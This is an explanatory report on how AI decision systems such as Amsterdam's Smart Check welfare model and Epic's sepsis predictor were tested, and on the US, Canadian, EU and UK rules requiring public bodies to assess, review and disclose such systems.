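The model finds the same share of fraud in both groups, and a flag is equally reliable in both. Yet an honest person in group B is more than twice as likely to face an investigation. The cause is arithmetic. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of flags that are wrong (the false discovery rate) and *t* the share of fraud found, then:

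Share of honest people flagged = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) × *t*

If *d* and *t* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the result must differ too. The developer could flag honest people equally often in both groups only by finding a different share of the fraud in each, or by accepting less reliable flags for one group. A more accurate model can narrow several of these gaps at once, but no model that makes mistakes can close them all.

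Choosing between measures therefore means choosing whom to protect. An honest claimant cares most about the risk of being wrongly flagged, while an investigator may care more about whether a flag is equally reliable for every group. The base rates also need checking, because past investigations may have concentrated on one group.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam faced this problem when it built Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit homes, so a wrongful flag could harm even an applicant who later received the benefit.

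The training data did not resemble ordinary applications. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also admitted that its staff had applied the label subjectively.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained results for the city's first model and compared several measures.

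| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of everyone flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of everyone wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures make the model look unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the last makes it look unfair to Dutch ones. The figures also imply that about 47 per cent of the Dutch applicants in this data warranted investigation, compared with 60 per cent of the others. The city chose to equalise the share of everyone wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

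The city tested the model by running it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

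The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among cases that warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases. This nearly closed the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the model's bias against full-time parents, which the city had not measured.

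In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city then told the public that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff. In 2023 it ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that deserved investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

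The city stopped the project in November 2023. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low, as one would expect from training data with so many suspicious cases. The reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, because the pilot was small. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 800 men and 12.2 per cent of 800 women, the relative gap of 22 per cent would have been within the margin of error. A correction that works on one set of applications may also fail on the next.

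It is also unclear how well the pilot could compare the model with people. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, leaving nothing to compare it with. If the model did replace the old screening, the city could not tell whether caseworkers would have shown the same bias on those applications.

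The tests protected most applicants, because the city found the problems before it used the model on everyone. But the city then returned to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point, because stopping a new system leaves the faults of the old one in place unless someone also acts on what the tests showed about them.

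### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells records software to hospitals, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model. Epic had developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

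In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published results from testing a model for predicting sepsis on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUC was only 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients but missed 67 per cent of those who developed sepsis, and only about 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

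Epic's large sample could not make up for how it defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. A warning at that point has little value because the doctor is already ordering treatment.

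According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false alarms, and pointed to another study that linked the system to lower mortality. The low threshold may explain some of the false alarms, but not the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any threshold. The other study concerns the outcome that matters most, but the link it found doesn't show that the system caused the lower mortality.

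Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, broadly in line with Epic's own figures, and the new version outperformed the first at all four systems. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

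The results varied widely between hospitals. To find 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting. At the 60 per cent detection level, between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged encounters were false alarms.

The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. At Michigan, they made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the share of cases found from 60 to about 42 per cent.

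A model's score can also depend on the definition of the illness. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. They got an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions they used. Under a rule that required only an AUC of at least 0.88, the same model would pass or fail based on the definition the tester chose.

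### When does a system need a fresh test?

A test result can become outdated even if nobody changes the software, because the people, the data or the relation between them may change after the test. This is called drift. It could affect the CV tool when applicants start writing CVs with chatbots. Dutta and colleagues checked for drift by recalculating the sepsis model's performance every week for almost six months, and found none.

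Drift is harder to measure once people act on a system's output. One common definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts these orders, more flagged patients will meet the definition, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues raise this problem in their study, though sepsis rates at their hospitals stayed close to earlier levels.

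Regular monitoring has the same statistical limits as testing before release. If the bank checks 200 decisions a month and the error rate is normally 5 per cent, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. The bank would probably notice within a month if the rate doubled, but could take much longer to notice a rise to 6 per cent.

Testing an update requires more than comparing overall scores. Suppose the old and new versions of the CV tool each make 50 mistakes on the same 1,000 applicants, but about different people. Both versions are equally accurate, but the update has changed the result for 100 applicants, and the new mistakes may fall mainly on one group.

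| Change | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Different applicants or patients | Compare recent error rates with the original test; test again in full if they pass a limit set in advance |
| New form, file format or data source | Run the same cases through the old and new versions, then a short silent trial |
| Retrained model, or a new model from the supplier | Repeat the full test on unseen cases and examine every changed decision |
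| New threshold | Recalculate the errors for each group |
| New use or location | Reconsider the harms and validate the system again in that setting |

The law does not always require these tests. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but a change in the applicants does not modify the system, so the provider would have to detect it through monitoring. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on medical AI, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in practice.

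### Should developers test their own systems?

Developers have to do much of the testing themselves because they can test every version, inspect the model's workings and fix a fault the same day. An outsider who arrives just before release can do little about a bad choice of training data. Developers' figures can also be accurate, as the results for Epic's second version suggest.

The danger is that the developer also chooses what counts as success. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Repeating Epic's calculation on Epic's data would have confirmed the flattering score. An independent tester adds most by questioning such choices and using cases that the developer has never seen.

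A single independent test doesn't settle how well a model performs either. Outside studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Vendors and critics could each cite the result that best supports their case.

Outside approval is also different from an outside test. Deloitte and Amsterdam's Personal Data Commission both approved Smart Check, but the problems appeared only when the city ran the model on new applications. A reviewer who only reads documents can find a missing safeguard but is unlikely to discover that a model will treat next year's applicants differently.

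Independent testers need access that the owner of the data may be unable or unwilling to give. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. This protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Access is even harder to get when a product contains another company's closed model, as in the recruitment tool that Punzi and colleagues describe.

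It is best for developers to test throughout and for an independent evaluator to repeat the decisive test before wide use, on recent cases from the place where people will use the system. The evaluator should also choose how to define the harm. This takes time and money, and a small town or clinic may have to share the work with other buyers of the same product. But the Michigan results appeared three years after Epic released its model, when hundreds of hospitals were already relying on it.

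## What must public bodies do before they use an AI system?

Before a public body uses an AI system that could seriously affect people, it usually has to assess the effects in writing, and some governments also require tests, a review and publication. US federal agencies must test and assess high-impact AI, and stop using it if they cannot meet seven minimum practices. Canadian departments must fill in a questionnaire whose score determines how much review and human control a system needs. Public bodies in the EU will have to register their use of high-risk systems. The UK mainly requires a published description of the system.

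### Why the state faces stricter rules

A family that loses its benefits cannot apply to another welfare office, whereas someone refused a loan can try another bank. Public decisions also have legal force, so an agency's refusal or penalty normally takes effect unless the person gets it overturned. The agency can often compel people to hand over the data it uses to judge them. For similar reasons, the Council of Europe's treaty applies in full to public authorities, and Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment mainly from public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

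Strict rules can delay a new AI system and leave the old process in place, and that process may be slow or biased too. They are easier to justify when a system is used for binding decisions about individuals than when it sorts an agency's mail. The American, Canadian and EU rules are all stricter when the stakes are higher, though they measure the stakes differently.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses software that automatically approves the eligibility of routine visitor visa applications, according to its *Uses of technology across the department*. An officer then checks whether the applicant is admissible and makes the final decision. None of the department's AI tools can refuse an applicant or recommend a refusal, according to its *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*. The software can still harm applicants. If it fails to recognise an eligible person's application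 as routine, that person may wait longer, and an officer who knows what the software did may read the file with more suspicion.

### Which federal uses count as high-impact in the United States?

Under memorandum M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for what an agency decides or does, and the result has a significant, material, binding or legal effect. The effect can be on civil rights or privacy, access to jobs, housing or credit, access to critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or the government's strategic assets. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human oversees it. The memorandum is stricter here than South Korea's guidelines, which exclude many systems if a person actually makes the final decision.

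The memorandum does not define "principal basis". Software that approves a visa applicant's eligibility by itself clearly meets the test, and software that only points out a missing document probably does not. A risk score that an officer reads alongside the full file is a harder case. The agency makes the first judgement about whether the test is met.

To limit disputes, the Office of Management and Budget listed 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. The table shows some of them.

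| Area | Examples of presumed high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Traffic control, fire safety, and robots or vehicles that could seriously injure people |
| Health care | Diagnosis, treatment, and the allocation of care under public insurance |
| Law enforcement | Identifying suspects, forecasting crime, and decisions on bail, sentencing or parole |
| Borders | Risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry, asylum or permission to travel |
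| Benefits and services | Eligibility, fraud detection and penalties |
| Federal employment | Screening applicants, setting pay and dismissing staff |
| Speech | Blocking, hiding or limiting the reach of protected speech |
| Translation | Translations that are legally binding or directly inform an agency's decision |

An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the conclusion at any time. Nobody outside the agency has to agree, but the agency must publish a summary of each such determination and its justification, so journalists and Congress can spot an implausible justification.

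### Testing when the vendor owns the model

An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, and the tests must reflect the outcomes it expects in the real world. It must also prepare plans to reduce the risks and identify the expected benefits. For the visa tool, an agency could compare the software's choices with officers' decisions on 2,000 recent applications. It should count, by nationality, the ineligible applicants the software would approve and the eligible ones it would leave in the slow queue.

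The memorandum sets no sample size, metric or pass mark. An agency could therefore run a poor test and still record the software as tested, unless the reviewer or the Office of Management and Budget objected.

Agencies often buy AI without access to the code, the model or the training data. The memorandum still requires the test in these cases. The agency can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

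In the second method, the vendor tests its own software. The agency can make this safer by withholding the officers' decisions, so that the vendor returns only the software's outputs and the agency scores them. The agency should also use new applications for each round of tests, because a vendor that keeps the old ones could train its software on them. The memorandum recommends checking for this problem.

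### The impact assessment and its reviewer

The agency's impact assessment must have seven kinds of content, which the table applies to the visa tool.

| Required content | What the agency might write |
|---|---|
| Purpose and expected benefit, compared with the existing process | Cut the wait for routine applications from 40 days to 15 |
| Quality and suitability of the data and the model | Five years of officers' decisions, with few applications from small countries |
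| Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it | Longer waits for eligible people from small countries; without the tool, long waits for everyone |
| Schedule and procedures for reassessment | Every year, and after any significant modification |
| Costs and expected savings | Licence fees, set against officers' time |
| Comments from an independent reviewer | Nobody tested applications with translated documents |
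| Signature of the person who accepts the risk | The head of the visa programme |

The requirement to consider the effects of not using AI is sensible because it makes the agency compare the tool with the delays applicants face now. But it can tilt the assessment towards approval if the agency describes those delays in detail and covers possible discrimination in a single sentence.

The reviewer is an insider who took no part in developing the AI. This person can see confidential files and knows how the programme works, but may depend on the managers who want to launch the tool. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official may accept it despite any objections. Under the memorandum, agencies should also place the power to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level". This puts the decision close to people who understand the programme but also have the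 most to gain from finishing on time.

### Five duties that continue after launch

The other five minimum practices mostly concern what happens once people depend on the system. All five are mandatory, but several contain qualifiers that give the agency some discretion.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Test and review the AI for harm, security problems and changes in its data or use | Reviews take place "where feasible" |
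| Training | Train and assess the staff who interpret and act on its output | The agency decides how often |
| Human oversight | Arrange oversight, intervention and accountability, with a fail-safe against significant harm | The fail-safe applies "when practicable" |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate"; an existing appeals process may be enough |
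| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use their comments in decisions | "Where appropriate" |

Officers examine an applicant's eligibility only when the visa tool has not approved it, so nobody discovers a wrong approval. To monitor the tool, the agency could send officers a random 5 per cent of the approved applications without telling them what the tool had decided.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

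A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people choose whether to take part. The memorandum does not specify how large or long a pilot can be. A three-month trial at one embassy would probably qualify, even though the agency could decide thousands of applications in that time.

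The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, but must find in writing that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. After an earthquake, for example, an agency might need to use AI to translate emergency calls before it could finish an impact assessment. The officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of the waiver.

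The memorandum does not cover AI used as part of a national security system, a legal category that includes intelligence and weapons systems and is governed by other policies. The intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices for their other AI, but the Defense Department is not. If the department used AI to screen civilian job applicants, it would have to test and assess the software but would not have to list it in a public inventory.

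The memorandum covers AI that agencies were already using and gave them until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices. An agency must "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that does not comply. For the visa tool, this would mean sending every application back to officers. FedScoop reported that a handful of departments were still finishing the work after the deadline.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

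M-25-21 keeps much of the memorandum it replaced, M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers federal technology, found that the new text "closely follows" the old one. It retains testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight. ML Strategies (2025) also noted that some safeguards for civil rights and privacy remained.

M-25-21's clearest structural change was to merge the 2024 memorandum's separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single "high-impact" category, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. This saves agencies from classifying a system twice. A medical tool, for instance, could affect both a patient's safety and access to care.

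The merger also removed protections that had applied only to rights-impacting AI. Under M-24-10, an agency had to assess whether the AI treated groups unfairly, notify people when it contributed to an adverse decision about them, and let them choose a human alternative where practicable. M-25-21 calls for plans to reduce unlawful discrimination, but it drops the individual notice and limits the right to opt out to pilot programs. M-24-10 also advised agencies not to use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks. M-25-21 has no such test, but it requires an agency to stop using the AI if it cannot properly reduce the risks.

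M-24-10 required agencies to comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, unless they had an extension or a waiver. M-25-21 also, in effect, extended that deadline by sixteen months.

### How purchasing rules reach vendors

M-25-21 binds agencies, but an agency that buys a visa tool needs the vendor's help to comply. The agency may need to know where the training data came from, which groups the vendor tested the tool on and whether a new version has changed the results. If the contract does not require the vendor to provide this information, the vendor can refuse.

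A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, replaced one from 2024, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Agencies should tell bidders when they plan a high-impact use and write the terms they need for compliance into the contract. The vendor then owes those duties to the agency, which can enforce them by withholding payment or ending the contract, but an applicant harmed by the software usually cannot enforce them.

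M-25-21 also recommends terms to ask for, including documentation of the AI's limitations, monitoring after the purchase, and protection against dependence on one vendor. Contracts should also bar a vendor from using government data to improve its commercial products without the agency's express permission. Large buyers benefit most from these terms, because a small agency that wants a standard product from a major AI company may have to accept the company's usual contract or go without.

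The April 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has firmer rules on access to software. A department that uses proprietary software must keep the right to test every released version for an audit, investigation or court case, and to bring in outside auditors. These rights are much easier to arrange for software installed on the department's own computers than for a model that a supplier runs remotely and updates often.

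### Canada's wider net

The Canadian directive covers any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The system's output does not have to be a principal basis for the decision. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers software that only gives an officer a score or a summary of the applicant's file. It also covers systems that do not use AI, but not those that merely apply a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

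The directive covers pilots whose results affect real people, so the embassy trial that could be exempt in the United States would need a full assessment in Canada. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them.

The directive applies to about 97 institutions, but the Canada Revenue Agency is excluded because of its own statute. National security systems are also excluded, although the guide urges departments to follow as much of the directive as they safely can. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government review board for an exception.

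### Scoring a visa tool

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment turns a department's answers into an impact level from I to IV. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again just before launch, and publishes the second version. The 65 risk questions produce a raw impact score of up to 169. The 41 mitigation questions, on safeguards such as consultation, data quality and appeals, produce a separate score of up to 77.

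Suppose a department scores a new visa triage tool as follows. The maximum scores come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, and the tool's scores are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Visa tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 24 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 30 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **88** |

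The raw score is 88 out of 169, or 52 per cent. The four levels have upper limits of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent, so the tool starts at Level III, "high impact".

The department can reduce the score by 15 per cent if it earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, which takes 62 of the 77. Suppose that it earns 64:

Mitigation = 64 / 77 = 83 per cent, so the reduction applies

Current score = 88 × 0.85 = 74.8

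Score percentage = 74.8 / 169 = 44 per cent, which is Level II

With three fewer mitigation points, or 61, the department would have scored only 79 per cent and received no reduction. The tool would then have stayed at Level III, where a person must make the final decision.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists the department's real triage system for overseas visitor visas at Level II. That result is not comparable with the example because an earlier version of the questionnaire had only 51 risk and 34 mitigation questions.

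### What each level triggers

The table summarises the main requirements in the April 2023 version of the directive.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice that the department uses automation | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
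| Explanation | General explanation of common results | Individual explanation of a refusal | Individual explanation of a refusal | Individual explanation of a refusal |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Special approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

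At every level, a department must also have processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor the results afterwards. It must consult its lawyers from the concept stage and tell people how to challenge a decision.

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to make systems more transparent, hold senior officials more accountable and strengthen testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A November 2024 draft, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, had proposed notice at all four levels and approval by an assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II. It would also have required departments to record complaints and each time staff overrode the system. For the visa tool, records of frequent overrides for one nationality could reveal a fault that the original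 test had missed.

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, peer reviewers should normally have at least five years of relevant experience and declare any conflict of interest. They first check the answers used to set the system's impact level, and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launching the system. For a Level IV system, the reviewers must produce two independent reports.

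This review is more independent than the American one because the guide recommends choosing experts from outside the department. But the experts do not have to repeat the department's tests, so they could miss a fault like the one in Amsterdam, which appeared only when the city ran its welfare model on new applications. A review can also be out of date. The one published with Canada's visa triage assessment dates from 2018, before the directive existed. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* acknowledges that this review does not cover everything the directive requires.

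### Does the score measure the right thing?

The Canadian score adds up points for very different things, so a system with a grave effect on people may not be placed at a high level. A system with the maximum score for both its decision and its impact, and no points elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent. That would put it at Level II, where it could decide cases without a person. A system with no points for impact could reach 69 per cent, which is Level III. No real system would be this lopsided, but these examples show how much the level depends on matters such as the type of data.

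The reduction for safeguards has a similar weakness. It depends on the total mitigation score, so good privacy protection can offset a risk of discrimination. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that scored zero on it but earned all the others would still have 87 per cent, well above the threshold.

The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it can understate risks. A department that has never checked how its visa tool affects people with disabilities may get a lower risk score than one that investigated and found a problem.

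Defenders of the score can fairly reply that it only sorts systems into four groups, and that without it a department would choose its own level. The department also has to publish its answers, so a lawyer who thinks the visa tool belongs at Level III can find the answer that kept it at Level II. The Treasury Board could keep the method and fix its worst faults by setting a minimum level for any system with a severe impact and scoring unknown risks as high.

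### Registration by public bodies in the EU

Article 49 of the European Union's AI Act also requires a public authority to register itself and its use of a listed high-risk system before using it, except for critical infrastructure. The registration must link to the provider's entry and, under the Act as adopted in 2024, summarise the authority's impact assessments. The high-risk duties for listed uses start on 2 December 2027, but public authorities have until August 2030 to comply for older systems whose design has not changed significantly.

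Under Article 26(8), a public authority that finds the provider has not registered a high-risk system must not use it, and must inform the provider or distributor. This is one of the easiest duties in the Act to follow, because a city clerk can check the registration in minutes. It also gives providers a commercial reason to register, since they would otherwise lose public customers. But registration does not show that anyone has checked the product. The providers of most listed systems assess their own work, so a badly tested system can still be properly registered.

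The EU treats visa tools as high-risk, but the public would learn less about one in the EU than in Canada. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure part of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Secrecy may be necessary for the signals that point to a forged document, but it is harder to defend for error rates or the existence of the tool. A government can publish an assessment and still withhold sensitive details, as Canada does. In one published assessment, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (2023) warns that it may keep a tool's rules secret to protect the immigration system.

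### The UK's transparency records

The UK has a lighter model, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since 2024, government policy has required central departments to publish a record for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. The record describes what the tool does, why the department uses it, what data it needs, how people oversee it, and which risks and safeguards the department has identified. The policy allows exemptions, for instance for national security.

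The standard includes no score for the tool and does not require a particular test or an outside review before the tool is used. A department can therefore publish an accurate record of a bad system. But a record takes little work to write, so the government can ask for records on many more tools than it could audit. Journalists and campaigners can then decide which tools to investigate.

The UK has meanwhile loosened some of its binding rules. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits automated decisions, including those made without human involvement, in more circumstances unless they involve especially sensitive data. Transparency records therefore matter more, but they cannot replace a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

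### What can a refused applicant do?

The four systems differ most in what they offer someone whom a decision has harmed.

| | United States, M-25-21 | Canada, directive | EU, AI Act | UK, transparency standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use the AI | A named agency official | The department; top official at Level III, ministers at Level IV | The public body | The department |
| Who reviews it first | An uninvolved person inside the agency | One or more experts from Level II | Nobody has to review the deployer's assessment | No required outside review |
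| What the public sees | An inventory of uses; summaries of waivers and of decisions that a listed use is not high-impact | The assessment results, and the peer review or a summary | A database entry with summaries, but not for police or migration | A description of the tool and its risks |
| Can an affected person enforce the duty? | No | Not directly | Partly, through complaints and a right to an explanation | Not through the standard itself |

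The EU offers the most remedies on paper. Anyone who believes that a public body has broken the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights group, examines this right in a study of available remedies. An explanation does not reverse a decision, but it can provide evidence for an appeal. Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a ministry may face much less financial pressure than a company.

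In Canada, the government can discipline a department that ignores the directive, but applicants have less recourse. Mabkhout, writing in a Canadian law journal, describes such directives as important tools of government that lack truly binding legal status. A refused applicant can still ask a court to review the decision. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant objected that immigration officials had used software to process his file. The Federal Court replied that it would uphold or set aside the decision based on its reasonableness, regardless of whether AI had played a part. This protects people from an unreasonable refusal, but a decision can look reasonable in one file even if the software treats a whole nationality unfairly.

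General laws sometimes do more than the AI rules. In 2020, the English Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, over the force's use of live facial recognition. One ground was Britain's equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect different groups. The police had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, and the manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential. The court held that the police had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though it did not find that it was. The equality duty therefore let a resident enforce something close to a duty to test.

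People can use these remedies only if they know that software was involved. The EU Act will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and Canada requires notice for at least its higher-impact systems. M-25-21 provides for human review and appeals "when appropriate" but dropped the earlier requirement to notify people of an adverse decision involving AI. An American applicant may therefore be able to appeal without knowing that AI was involved, which is the best reason to do so. Agencies could fix this by adding a sentence about the AI's role to the refusal letter.

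## Are the duties obeyed, and do they prevent harm?

Public bodies and companies obey these duties unevenly, and there is almost no evidence on whether they prevent harm. Many US agencies have completed the required paperwork, but several missed the deadline and others avoided the work by moving a system into a lower-risk category. Few employers in New York City have published the bias audits that a local hiring law requires. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have no compliance record because the first of them do not start until December 2027.

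It is easier to check whether an agency completed its paperwork than whether the paperwork changed a decision or reduced harm. An agency can complete an impact assessment without changing anything, and even when it does change a system, the change may not make anyone safer.

### The April 2026 deadline in the United States

US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, about twice as many as for 2024, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies classed 445 of these as high-impact, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), a rebuilt version of the official data. Memorandum M-25-21 gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact uses or stop those uses.

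FedScoop contacted 28 agencies that month for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and compared their answers with their public inventories.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for each of 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others out of deployment |
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use |
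| NASA | Told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system; had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
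| Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Had posted no update |

The survey measured what agencies reported, and NASA's two accounts show how much a press statement can differ from the record. A completed field does not prove that the entry is accurate.

Homeland Security posted its update in July, but Justice still had not done so in August, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). In its January inventory, the FBI, which is part of Justice, listed nine deployed high-impact uses and had completed none of the requirements for any of them. The bureau's AI chief said in August that it had 139 approved uses, although the inventory contained 50. Some of the unlisted uses may be new, and the FBI promised to include later approvals in its next inventory. She said a review board tests each use, so the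 bureau may be doing more testing than it reports.

In the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, more than 80 per cent of the risk management fields were empty across all records, according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. This does not by itself show that the department neglected its duties, because only high-impact uses need these safeguards. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reported 134 uses between them, over half the department's total, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The department therefore had fewer than 268 uses. A little over 50 of these were high-impact, so close to four in five entries could properly have left the fields blank.

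### Avoiding the duty by changing the label

Under the memorandum, an agency no longer has to test or assess a system once it decides that the system is not high-impact. Agencies decided this about 110 uses that the government presumes to be high-impact, about one for every four they classed as high-impact. Some of these decisions are probably right, since an assistant that drafts routine emails is rarely a principal basis for a decision, but outsiders can judge them only if the agency gives its reasons.

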